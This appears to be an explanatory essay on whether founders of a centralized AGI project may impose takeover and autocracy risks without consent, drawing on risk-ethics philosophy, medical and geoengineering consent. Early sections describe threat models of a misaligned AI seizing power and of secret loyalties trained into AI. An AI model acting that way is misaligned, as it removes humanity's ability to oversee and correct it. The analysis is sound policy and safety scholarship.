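# The ethics of imposing catastrophic risk without consent: the case of centralized AGI projects

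## What risks would a centralized AGI project trade against each other?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. In a centralized AGI project, only one body in a country, an alliance or the world trains the most advanced AI. Since 2024, a US government commission and several researchers have proposed or examined such projects. Supporters think a body without competitors could develop AGI more carefully. Critics worry about what the people in charge could do if they alone had AGI.

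A *risk imposition* is an act that creates or raises the chance of harm to someone else. A motorist imposes a small risk on every pedestrian along the road. The founders of a centralized AGI project would impose a much larger one on nearly everybody alive, most of whom would have had no say. The companies now competing to build AGI also impose risks on the whole world, so rejecting the project would not leave anyone safe, and pursuing it might lower one danger while raising another.

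A centralized AGI project might lower the risk of a *misaligned takeover*, in which AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend take control from humanity. Such a takeover could cause human extinction, or people could survive with no further control over their future. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give the usual argument for fearing this outcome. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned system able to take them from humanity would have a motive to do so, whatever its other goals. Some critics reply that AGI might act from a bundle of learned habits and never pursue a single goal so relentlessly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that even such a system would probably be able to plan, and would then recognize that power is useful. They call the argument credible but do not claim that it is established.

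A centralized AGI project might raise the risk of *autocracy*, which here means lasting rule by one person or a small group whom nobody else can remove. Past dictators needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. A ruler with obedient AGI would need far fewer of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that nobody can use AGI to seize power unless it does roughly what they want. Engineers who learn to prevent a misaligned takeover may therefore also help a would-be autocrat. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view, how far one risk rises as the other falls depends on the alignment technique and on who governs its use.

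### What makes a project centralized

A centralized project differs from strict regulation in how many organizations can train frontier systems. A regulator might license five companies, inspect them and forbid the riskiest training runs, but five companies would still hold comparable systems. Centralization also doesn't depend on who owns the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to nationalize the AI companies, but a state could own several companies and run them as rivals. It could also centralize development while leaving the companies private, by hiring one of them to do all the frontier training.

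*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a legal route by which the US government might centralize AGI development. The Defense Production Act allows the president to compel companies to accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. By monopolizing the computing power that frontier training requires, the government could in effect ban such training everywhere else in the country without formally nationalizing any company. It is disputed whether this would work in practice, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

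The trade-off also depends on which developers the project includes. Most current proposals are for a Western project, which would end competition among American companies but leave Chinese developers outside it.

### How one project might lower the risk of takeover

Competing companies have a reason to cut corners on testing, since a rival may pull ahead while they test. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that merging the competitors would reduce racing among Western developers. It would also leave fewer projects that could go wrong. If two projects each ran a 10 percent risk of causing a misaligned takeover, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Real projects use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so their failures would tend to coincide,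 and removing one project would reduce the risk by less than this calculation suggests.

A merged project might also have more time. Hadshar and Davidson attach special importance to the period between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), when AI first threatens humanity's existence and safety work is most valuable. A developer who has pooled the computing power of several companies could enter that period with a long lead over China and use part of the lead to pause. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the same reasoning in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. AGI would then arrive sooner, which he accepts in exchange for the ability to stop and start. He thinks even a pause of a few months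 could be hugely valuable.

Another risk is theft of a trained model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers that determines its abilities. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Thieves might develop it further without the original developer's precautions, and if they worked for a rival state, they would also eliminate the lead that was supposed to allow a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that developers may be unable to keep well-resourced states out without government help. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and a government to help defend them.

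None of these gains is certain. The Chinese government might respond to a Western merger with a faster one of its own, which would shrink the lead. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example through a blockade of Taiwan, which Hadshar and Davidson mention. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project, and with fewer independent teams it might have fewer good ideas. If a government founds a project to beat China, its officials will also find it hard to argue for stopping halfway, even with a comfortable lead.

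A single project would also be a more tempting target, so foreign intelligence services would try harder to break in and would probably start earlier, before the defenses were ready. If the project grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson do not know whether centralizing would raise or lower the overall risk of theft.

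Competition can also improve safety. Rival companies scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and customers may prefer the safer product if they can tell which it is. Teams inside a single project may still race each other. That leaves reduced competition among Western companies as the only benefit Hadshar and Davidson consider probable, and they are unsure how large it would be.

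### How one project might raise the risk of autocracy

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that centralization would raise the risk of autocracy, though not necessarily by how much. A merger would remove competing companies, whose engineers can understand what a developer is doing and have a commercial motive to expose abuse. The gravest abuse they have in mind is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or faction. Outsiders of comparable skill might detect it if several companies were at the frontier, but if there were only one, most of the people able to look for it would work there.

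Access to the technology would also narrow. A company with competitors must sell its best systems or lose customers to a rival that does, so businesses, public agencies and political opponents all get AI nearly as good as the developer's own. A monopolist could keep its best systems in-house. That gap would help anyone planning a coup, and Hadshar and Davidson add that it would weaken everyone outside the project even without a coup, because they expect advanced AI to become a main source of people's ability to shape their own lives.

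A centralized project would have closer ties with government because officials have limited attention. A president could be deeply involved with one developer but not with five. The project would gain access to the state's resources, and neither the project nor the government would be independent enough to restrain the other.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever sits on the project's governing board would decide whose instructions AGI obeys. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It would then effectively be the world's government. This scenario is speculative, and it depends on AI progress being very fast, long-lasting and confined to one developer. A private company is the least likely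 developer to get that far, because its own government would be watching and could seize control of it, whereas a national project has no government above it. The paper nevertheless favors governments over companies, because corporate boards have no experience of governing political power, and several governments over one, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

There is some risk of autocracy even without a merger, because one company could pull far ahead of the others and its chief executive could end up with the powers just described. The AI Futures Project has predicted that the present race will end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which is nearly the opposite of a single project.

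### Verdicts on the exchange

Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They doubt that it would reduce takeover risk much, because China would speed up and a government could regulate the worst of the racing among Western companies without merging them. They weigh this limited benefit against an extreme concentration of power, and they have seen no plan that looks nearly robust enough to contain it.

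They also acknowledge that they could be wrong if governments cannot regulate the race or secure several companies at once, or if China lacks the chips to respond. Most important for the ethics, they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent and have not modeled how that risk trades off against the other. A reader who thinks the chance is 40 percent could accept the rest of their argument and still want a centralized project. They add that the difference between a well-designed project and a badly designed one is larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

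MacAskill, by contrast, tentatively favors a centralized project, provided that it is international. His model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global communications satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would give up training frontier models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone, but the largest decisions would need two-thirds. He prefers this to an American government project because it would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely, and to regulated private companies because a monopoly leaves more time to deal with misalignment. His main doubts include concentration of power, bureaucracy and the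 novelty of the arrangement. The nine countries contain fewer than one in ten of the people whom the project would put at risk, and he concedes that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

Advocates of a national project usually start by citing rivalry with China. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this policy, including that a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains a decisive strategic advantage from AGI, and that somebody else is racing for it or soon will be. If both are true, the moral case for a national project is stronger than its advocates tend to make it, because the alternative to American control might be control by an authoritarian state. Centralizing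 could then reduce the risk of autocracy as well as the risk of takeover. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that merging the American companies would much improve the odds of winning, because they expect China to respond in kind. Much of the disagreement over national projects is about how China would respond, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### AI development in late 2026

No centralized AGI project exists as of December 2026. A handful of companies dominate the field. Adam Conner writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

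Over the past year the US government has gained considerable power over what AI companies release. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until July 1. Later in June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model more widely in July after the administration approved. Conner, whose think tank leans left, calls this licensing in all but name. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

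The public cannot read the White House's framework for testing AI models. The White House finished it in August but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. In November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

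Other official ventures are less centralized than they sound. The administration compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) counts 278 projects in the first round, mostly led by universities, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. The Super Intelligence Force, whose four leaders Trump named in October, coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. It has no budget or statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump has also looked into government stakes in the AI companies, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). Such stakes would change who profits from the companies but not how many there are.

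These events show that a government can hold back a frontier model without merging companies, which supports the hope of restraining several developers from outside. But they also show one presidency acquiring influence over all the leading American developers at once, under rules it does not disclose. If that continues, the developers may already be less independent than they were when Hadshar and Davidson wrote their comparison, and merging them would add less to the risk of autocracy.

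### An illustration in figures

The moral arguments are easier to compare with numbers. The following percentages are invented for illustration. They treat takeover and autocracy as mutually exclusive and ignore every other danger.

| | Misaligned takeover | Autocracy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several unregulated projects | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| One centralized project | 10% | 15% | 75% |

The table assumes that centralizing halves the risk of takeover. This assumption strongly favors the project, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt it. The table also assumes that centralizing triples the risk of autocracy, and it leaves out regulated competition, which might do better than either arrangement.

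The chance of escaping both disasters is the same in each row, so the choice depends on how bad a person would find autocracy compared with a misaligned takeover. If a takeover counts as a loss of 1 and autocracy as a loss of *d*, the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.05*d* with several projects and 0.10 + 0.15*d* with one. The two are equal when *d* is 1. The single project has the lower expected loss for anyone who would find autocracy less bad than a takeover. At *d* = 0.5, for example, it reduces the expected loss from 0.225 to 0.175.

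The founders would cut the chance of a takeover from 20 to 10 percent, but they would also raise everyone's chance of living under rulers whom nobody can remove, from 5 to 15 percent. Hardly any of the people concerned would have agreed to this. May the founders make that trade without asking them?

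## What is wrong with exposing people to a risk that may never harm them?

If a centralized AGI project turned out well, its founders could say that they had hurt nobody. On the illustrative figures, that outcome has a 75 percent chance. Philosophers call a risk a *pure risk* if the harm it threatens never happens. Most think imposing one can be wrong, but they disagree about why.

The usual example is a game of Russian roulette. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) describes a version in which a woman's housemate points a revolver at her while she sleeps and pulls the trigger. Only one chamber holds a bullet, the gun does not fire, and the housemate never plays again. Suppose the woman never finds out, and her life continues exactly as it would have otherwise. Nearly everyone still judges that the housemate wronged her. Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against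 Risk Imposition* that a bystander could permissibly have used force to stop such a game, and that no amount of enjoyment would have justified playing it.

It is harder to say what the sleeper could complain about, since nothing happened to her. Some of the answers philosophers have proposed apply to AGI much better than others.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argues that being at risk is itself bad for people, because they want to be safe and anyone who endangers them frustrates that desire. Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. He compares this to a man who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski, and who gains nothing from the snow if he stays at home. In the same way, frustrating someone's desire to avoid risk doesn't harm her if the injury never comes. A few people may want safety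 for its own sake, and exposure might harm them, but the housemate wronged the sleeper whether or not she was one of them.

Bowen also finds a problem in the arithmetic. Suppose an electric shock reduces a person's well-being by 100 units, and Ann has a 50 percent chance of a shock while Beth has a 25 percent chance. If exposure to a risk is itself a harm proportional to the probability, Ann loses 50 units and Beth 25 even if neither gets a shock. If both get one, Ann loses 150 in total and Beth 125. It is hard to believe that Ann is worse off after the same shock just because hers was more likely. Finkelstein's solution is that the harm of the outcome includes the harm of the risk, so each woman loses 100 in all. But then the shock leaves Ann only 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, and Beth 75, which is just as hard to believe.

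A probability of harm may also describe only the group exposed, rather than each person in it. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about workers who breathe a toxin that will give a quarter of them a severe respiratory disease. If the world is deterministic, each worker either has the characteristics that lead to the disease or lacks them. The 25 percent figure is then true of the group but is not a further fact about any one worker's condition.

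An AGI system might be similar. Once engineers have trained it, whether it will try to take power may already be settled, and an estimate of 10 percent would reflect only their ignorance. If the system proved harmless, they would have harmed nobody by switching it on, but they would still have risked everyone's life. Perry thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a person's rights even though the risk is not a harm.

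Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, accepts that risk can harm people through its consequences, such as distress, but only in a narrow range of cases. A publicly announced AGI project could well be one of them, since a great many people might worry about it for years. But distress cannot be their whole complaint, because the founders could then answer it by working in secret, which would make their conduct worse. Zhou defends a stronger view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, arguing that mere exposure to an unwanted risk can harm people, while granting that this position is widely unpopular.

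### Lost options and broken expectations

John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by reducing their autonomy. To live autonomously, a person needs a range of worthwhile options, and other people's risky conduct can take some of them away without her noticing. Oberdiek compares this to laying a trap. Even if nobody ever steps in it, stepping there is no longer an acceptable choice. Maheshwari's *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (2024) summarizes a similar account by Maria Paola Ferretti, based on freedom. Ferretti argues that imposing a risk on someone reduces the combinations of actions that person is free to carry out.

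A reviewer of Oberdiek's work in Jotwell (2013), an online journal of legal scholarship, objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically, since someone who happens to miss every trap still crosses the field. Bowen adds that the sleeper was not choosing anything when her housemate pulled the trigger. The housemate might have ended all her later choices, but they were still open to her when she woke up. A further difficulty is that babies and people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease cannot lead autonomous lives, so the housemate could not reduce their autonomy by playing roulette on them, yet doing so would plainly be wrong.

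The analogy with a trap also fits AGI imperfectly. A trap makes one path worse than the others, so people who know about it go around it. A misaligned takeover would reach people wherever they were and whatever they had chosen to do, so it is hard to name the option they have lost. Oberdiek's account fits long-term plans better. Having children or saving for old age is less attractive if one's society may soon end or fall under permanent dictatorship. Someone who gives up such plans because of the project has a real complaint, but it covers only part of what seems wrong, since people who never hear of the project are in just as much danger.

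On Rahul Kumar's account, the housemate wrongs the sleeper by violating her legitimate expectation about how other people will behave toward her, whether or not she loses anything. The same explanation works for an example in Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, in which a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices the car. People are entitled to expect drivers to be sober but not to stay at home, so a careful driver who passes the same pedestrian does nothing wrong.

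Kumar's account depends on knowing which expectations are legitimate. Bowen argues that imposing risk is disrespectful only because people already have a duty not to do it, so disrespect cannot explain why it is wrong. One could likewise say that the sleeper's expectation is legitimate only because her housemate already had a duty not to shoot. Law and long practice have roughly settled how much care people owe one another on the roads, but nobody has settled this for AGI, so Kumar's account cannot by itself show that the founders have fallen short. It does support the minimal demand that people who risk other people's lives should have a good reason.

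Maheshwari (2024) suggests more simply that a housemate who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman acts wrongly because killing her would be wrong. If asked what was bad about the game, most people would say that the housemate could have killed her, and would not mention autonomy or frustrated desires. This also explains why risking someone's death is worse than risking a bruise. Maheshwari does not reject the other accounts, and thinks the housemate's conduct could be wrong for several reasons at once. Others add that the housemate had unchecked power over the sleeper.

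If Maheshwari is right, the founders cannot dismiss the complaint by pointing out that everything went well. The wrongness of what they risked still counts against them, and bringing about human extinction or permanent dictatorship would be about as wrong as anything could be. But the explanation does not show when a risk is acceptable. Maheshwari grants that people may drive to work, although each journey risks killing somebody and killing somebody is wrong. A further principle is needed to explain why the commuter's risk is acceptable and the housemate's is not.

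### A right against risk and the problem of paralysis

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) proposes that everyone has a right against others imposing any risk of harm on them, however small. Such a right would explain why the housemate needed the sleeper's consent and why a bystander could have used force. McCarthy builds on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory of rights, though Thomson had argued that this right does not exist.

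The main objection to a right against being exposed to risk is that it would forbid ordinary activities, which philosophers call the *problem of paralysis*. In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm violates someone's rights, if causing that harm would violate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) begins its discussion of rights with this question. Suppose that any probability is enough. A driver slightly raises the chance of death for everyone along the road. Making toast, which is Smith's example, has a chance on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills a neighbor. If each person put at risk could forbid the activity, nobody could drive or cook.

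One reply is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Nozick doubted that anyone who believes in rights could accept this. Stealing a penny violates its owner's rights, so a harm that is sure to happen can violate rights however small it is, and it is unclear why a risk should have to reach a minimum probability to do so.

Smith shows that a threshold would also permit some versions of Russian roulette. Suppose the limit is a one in 500,000 chance of death. A player picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers at random, knowing that only one bullet is loaded among them all, and fires it at a sleeping woman. The chance of killing her is one in 600,000, which is under the limit, but it would be right to stop him by force.

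Risks to large groups are a bigger problem for a probability threshold. McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbor will face a one in 100,000 chance of death. If he dumps it in a river, a million people will each face a one in a million chance. If the threshold for infringing a right lies between those two probabilities, he infringes a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river, which is 100,000 times as many.

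A threshold would be hard to apply even without these cases. Nobody has given a convincing reason for choosing any particular number, and people rarely know even roughly how likely each of their actions is to harm someone.

Smith proposes keeping a threshold but basing it on whether the harm would be a normal result of the action, meaning one that needs no special explanation, rather than on its probability. If a toaster killed a neighbor, people would want to know about the faulty wiring and why nobody raised the alarm. If a man playing roulette killed someone, nobody would need to ask how it had happened, no matter how many revolvers he had chosen from. Smith concludes that people have a right against harms that would be normal, so the roulette player infringes a right but the man with the toaster does not. He admits that his account of why normality should matter so much is speculative.

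**Infringement with compensation.** McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbor's right but denies that this makes it wrong. Suppose you need a drug to save your life, and the only supply belongs to someone who is away on vacation. You may take what you need even though the owner has a right that you not take it, but you must compensate the owner afterward. McCarthy treats risk in the same way. The larger the expected harm to the person at risk, the more good an action has to do to be permissible. The pleasure of a drive in the country is enough to justify a tiny risk, while justifying the risk of speeding might take a critically injured passenger. Some exposures, such as to high levels of radiation, are so dangerous that normally no amount of good would justify them.

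A driver could not pay everyone in advance for each small risk, because that would mean finding every pedestrian and working out what to pay them. McCarthy therefore lets the driver pay only if an accident happens. He argues that a guarantee of full payment for any injury already compensates people for the risk, because they end up no worse off whether or not the injury occurs.

Few people can give such a guarantee. The man making toast could not pay for a fire that destroyed the whole street, and no payment would compensate a neighbor who died in it. If he must guarantee full compensation before imposing the risk, he may not make toast, and we return to paralysis. If he may impose the risk without a guarantee, compensation is not what makes it permissible, and a small pleasure is enough to outweigh someone's right. Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for so little.

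McCarthy also has to explain why a Sunday drive is permissible if a round of roulette with a million chambers is not, even though both carry the same risk and may give the same pleasure. He suggests that the roulette player intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play a very low-risk round of roulette on his neighbor after a stranger offers to make him toast if he does. The man only wants toast and has no wish to endanger his neighbor, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill.

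**Mutual exchange.** Sven Ove Hansson, who studies the ethics of risk, would allow people to trade risks. You let me drive near you, and I let you drive near me. Most exchanges would involve different kinds of risk and benefit, and nobody could negotiate each one. Hansson therefore asks whether a risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving and cooking can pass this test without a numerical threshold or a payment to each neighbor. The housemate's game fails because the sleeper gets nothing from a system that allows such games. The proposal leaves open what makes a system fair, but it requires less of ordinary people than the other two replies.

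### A right against risk applied to the project

The founders of a centralized project cannot use the problem of paralysis as an excuse, because the risks they impose are enormous compared with those of driving or making toast. For the sake of argument, McCarthy counts a one in 100,000 chance of death as high. In the illustrative figures, centralizing raises everyone's chance of living under an autocracy by ten percentage points, which is 10,000 times as much. If the true increase were only a thousandth of that, it would still be ten times McCarthy's figure. The comparison is rough because autocracy and death are different harms, but no plausible adjustment would make the risk trivial. If takeover is counted as well, everyone alive would face a one in four chance of disaster under the single project, which is higher than the sleeper's roughly one in six chance of being shot.

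A right strict enough to rule out the project could therefore still permit driving and cooking. Not intending the danger is no defense for the founders, just as it was no defense for the man with the broken toaster.

Smith's test of normality is a little more lenient toward the founders. It also has the advantage that it can be applied without knowing the probabilities, which for AGI are guesses. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that a misaligned system would have a motive to seek power whatever its goals, a takeover by such a system would need no special explanation. Autocracy would need explaining if the project had strong independent checks, because several of them would have to fail, but it would hardly need explaining if the checks were weak. On Smith's view, then, the founders might avoid infringing one part of the right by building good enough safeguards.

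A mutual exchange of risks does not obviously justify the founders' project. Motorists endanger one another, but most of the people the project would endanger could not impose a comparable risk in return. The danger of autocracy is especially one-sided, since the founders or their successors could be the autocrats. The founders would have to offer something else in exchange, such as greater safety from takeover or a share in what AGI produces, and whether that would be fair depends on who gets the benefits.

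None of this proves that the project ought to stop. On the same figures, the competing companies also impose a one in four chance of disaster, so the people at risk have a complaint against them too. If both risks are too large for any amount of good to justify, both arrangements are impermissible, and a government that has to deal with one or the other still does not know which to prefer.

One response is that rights restrict what each person may do but do not require anyone to minimize total risk. Founders who abandon the project would then have done nothing wrong, even if the remaining companies were more dangerous. An engineer who declines to join the project could reasonably make this argument. The argument is weaker for a government, because it could restrain the companies. Steigleder thinks that rights create duties to help people as well as duties to leave them alone, and he discusses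 the obligations of states to deal with catastrophic risks.

McCarthy's account of self-defense allows force against someone who is about to infringe other people's rights impermissibly, provided that the force is necessary and proportionate. A government could use this argument to halt a company's dangerous training run, and perhaps to take over the company if regulation would not work. But the argument does not justify exposing billions of people to a greater chance of autocracy under the merged project, because those people have not endangered anyone. In McCarthy's theory, the founders would need either their consent or a good that sufficiently outweighs the burden on them.

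## Is the consent of those at risk required, and could they give it?

McCarthy's theory leaves two possible justifications open to the founders of a centralized AGI project, and consent would be the simpler one. If everyone alive had knowingly accepted a greater chance of autocracy in return for a smaller chance of takeover, it would be hard to say whom the founders had wronged. Medicine has the most detailed rules for this kind of agreement.

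### Consent in medicine

A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits battery unless the patient has consented. Some philosophers call this the moral "magic" of consent, because it makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent works only if the patient is capable of making decisions, has learned and understood the main risks, and agrees voluntarily. She must also be able to refuse. A Jehovah's Witness may turn down a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if it would save her life and her doctors disagree with her choice.

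The founders could properly inform people about AGI even though nobody knows the probabilities. Patients can validly consent to an early drug trial before anyone knows all the side effects, as long as the researchers hide nothing. The founders could likewise tell people that a 10 percent risk of takeover is a guess. Getting people to understand the risks would be harder. Many participants in clinical trials misread statistics about risk and overestimate the benefits, even after a plain explanation in their own language.

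Whether people could agree voluntarily depends on who is asking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think a person is coerced if her agreement is extracted by a threat to leave her much worse off than she is now or ought to be. The founders might tell the public to accept a single project or live with a 20 percent chance of takeover. A government that said this after trying and failing to stop the race would resemble the American military surgeons who amputated crushed legs after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Their patients had no decent alternative, but their consent still counted. An AI company that could halt its own training, but says it will keep racing unless the public accepts a merger on its terms, is more like a robber who threatens to kill people unless they hand over their money.

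Autocracy raises a further difficulty because nobody could withdraw from it. Someone who joins a medical trial can leave at any time, and the encyclopedia suggests that people may be unable to sign away this right, just as they cannot sell themselves into slavery. Patients do accept irreversible risks whenever they have major surgery, and agreeing to a 15 percent chance of autocracy is not the same as agreeing to autocracy. Still, even fully informed consent might not be enough if it put at risk everyone's ability to refuse anything in the future.

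### A veto for everyone

A doctor normally needs the consent of one patient, while a large technical project can affect many people. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, counts this among the most prominent differences between medicine and technology. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström draws on Hansson's work to describe the dilemma this creates for large projects. If informed consent works as it does in medicine, any affected person can stop the project. The founders of an AGI project would need consent from about eight billion people, and even if only one in a million objected, 8,000 people would veto it. If the founders instead go ahead with most people's approval, the rest cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent.

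A veto for everyone would also bring back the problem of paralysis. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates." Elsewhere he objects that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal without giving them a part in working out the alternatives. This is a serious problem for AGI because someone might dislike both the single project and the unregulated race and want several closely regulated companies, but she could not express that by answering yes or no to the founders' plan.

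A society could avoid most of these stalemates by requiring everyone's consent only for catastrophic risks. But competing companies endanger everyone too, so people could use even this limited veto against either option. On the illustrative figures, someone who thinks autocracy is twice as bad as a misaligned takeover (*d* = 2) has an expected loss of 0.30 with several projects and 0.40 with one, so she would veto the single project. Someone for whom *d* is 0.5 would veto the competing projects. As Hansson observes, actual consent is little help when every option carries risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others want to impose.

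Halting all frontier training might avoid this deadlock, if anyone could enforce a halt. But if no one can, and the project would make nearly everyone safer, a universal veto would let one person keep billions of others in greater danger. That person might be a dictator who wants AGI for himself, and it is hard to believe that he has a moral right to block the project.

In *Risk and Consent* (1982), the philosopher Douglas MacLean argues that centralized decisions that impose risks need a justification, and that the consent of the people affected is the most promising one. He doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will help much in deciding how safe is safe enough. But he thinks it is impossible to get actual consent from large numbers of people, so he turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models, and those that could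 justify more are more controversial.

### The case of geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Häggström thinks it may be the closest analogy to superhuman AI in the literature on consent, because it could greatly affect nearly everyone on Earth. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines for governing geoengineering, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and, ideally, obtain their informed consent in advance. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong considers three possibilities for what this could mean in practice.

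*Explicit consent* is the kind a patient gives to treatment. Nobody could obtain it from the whole world for geoengineering, and people not yet born cannot give it at all, although they will inherit the altered climate. It is also unclear how consent could be voluntary when nobody can opt out of living in that climate. These problems apply equally to AGI.

*Implied consent* is consent inferred from what people do in similar situations. On this argument, people who already accept a technology about as risky as geoengineering have in effect accepted geoengineering. Wong replies that comparing the two risks requires an objective measure, and the probabilities for geoengineering are unknown. People may also apply different values in different parts of life, so the risks someone accepts at work for higher pay may not show what she would accept from a government. Anyone who claims to know the correct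 measure can also make decisions for everyone else without asking them.

The inference is even weaker for AGI, because there is no comparable technology that people already accept. In the illustrative figures, the project has a one in four chance of ending in disaster for everybody. People who fly or live near a nuclear plant have not accepted a comparable risk. People who use a chatbot have not accepted it either, since they would face the same danger if they stopped.

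*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under specified conditions, such as being fully rational or choosing from a fair starting point. The founders could claim it without asking anybody. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that such consent has any authority, since nobody has actually agreed to anything. If its force comes from the fairness of the conditions, the founders might as well appeal to fairness directly. People in the imagined situation may also disagree with one another. Hansson points out that they could not all be expected to follow the same rule for choosing under risk. Some would put avoiding the worst possible outcome above everything else, while others would choose the option with the best average outcome. With AGI they would also disagree about *d*, since some people would rather die than live under a permanent dictatorship and others would not.

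Wong argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on the kind of democracy they believe in, and he does not conclude that getting consent is hopeless. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions tend to insist on explicit consent, while those who favor representative government may be satisfied if legitimate institutions decide. So critics who call a project illegitimate simply because nobody asked each person are relying on a disputed theory of democracy.

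Wong discusses a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that decisions about geoengineering are legitimate if made by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Such a standard might allow the founders of an AGI project to proceed without each person's consent, but no institution behind any of the proposed projects represents everyone affected.

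AGI also differs from geoengineering in ways that make consent harder to obtain. Nobody could call off a misaligned takeover, whereas governments could stop spraying sulphates, though the suppressed warming would then return quickly. Geoengineering can proceed from computer models to small field trials before anyone deploys it, so there are several points at which to ask the public, though critics already worry that research will build momentum toward deployment. With AGI, the dangerous step might be a training run or the first use inside the company, and there might be no later stage at which to ask. Finally, an autocracy would abolish or control the institutions through which people could object, such as elections and courts, which would survive a change in climate.

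Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering if those who refuse contributed most to the emissions causing the crisis. A similar argument about AGI might justify overruling a company that objects to a merger while its own racing endangers everyone, but not a farmer in Bangladesh who has done nothing to cause the race. The argument could even count against the project's founders, if they are the leading developers or the government that encouraged them.

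### Silence, elections and public health

People's failure to object to the AGI project does not show whether they agree to it, because they cannot opt out and many have never heard of the plan. The founders might call this silence tacit consent, and silence does sometimes express consent. A patient who holds out her arm when a nurse approaches with a syringe does not need to sign anything. But she can see what is about to happen, everyone understands the gesture, and she could easily pull her arm away. Some countries also presume that people agree to donate their organs after death unless they have registered an objection. Defenders stress how easy it is to opt out, but critics still call the presumed consent a fiction.

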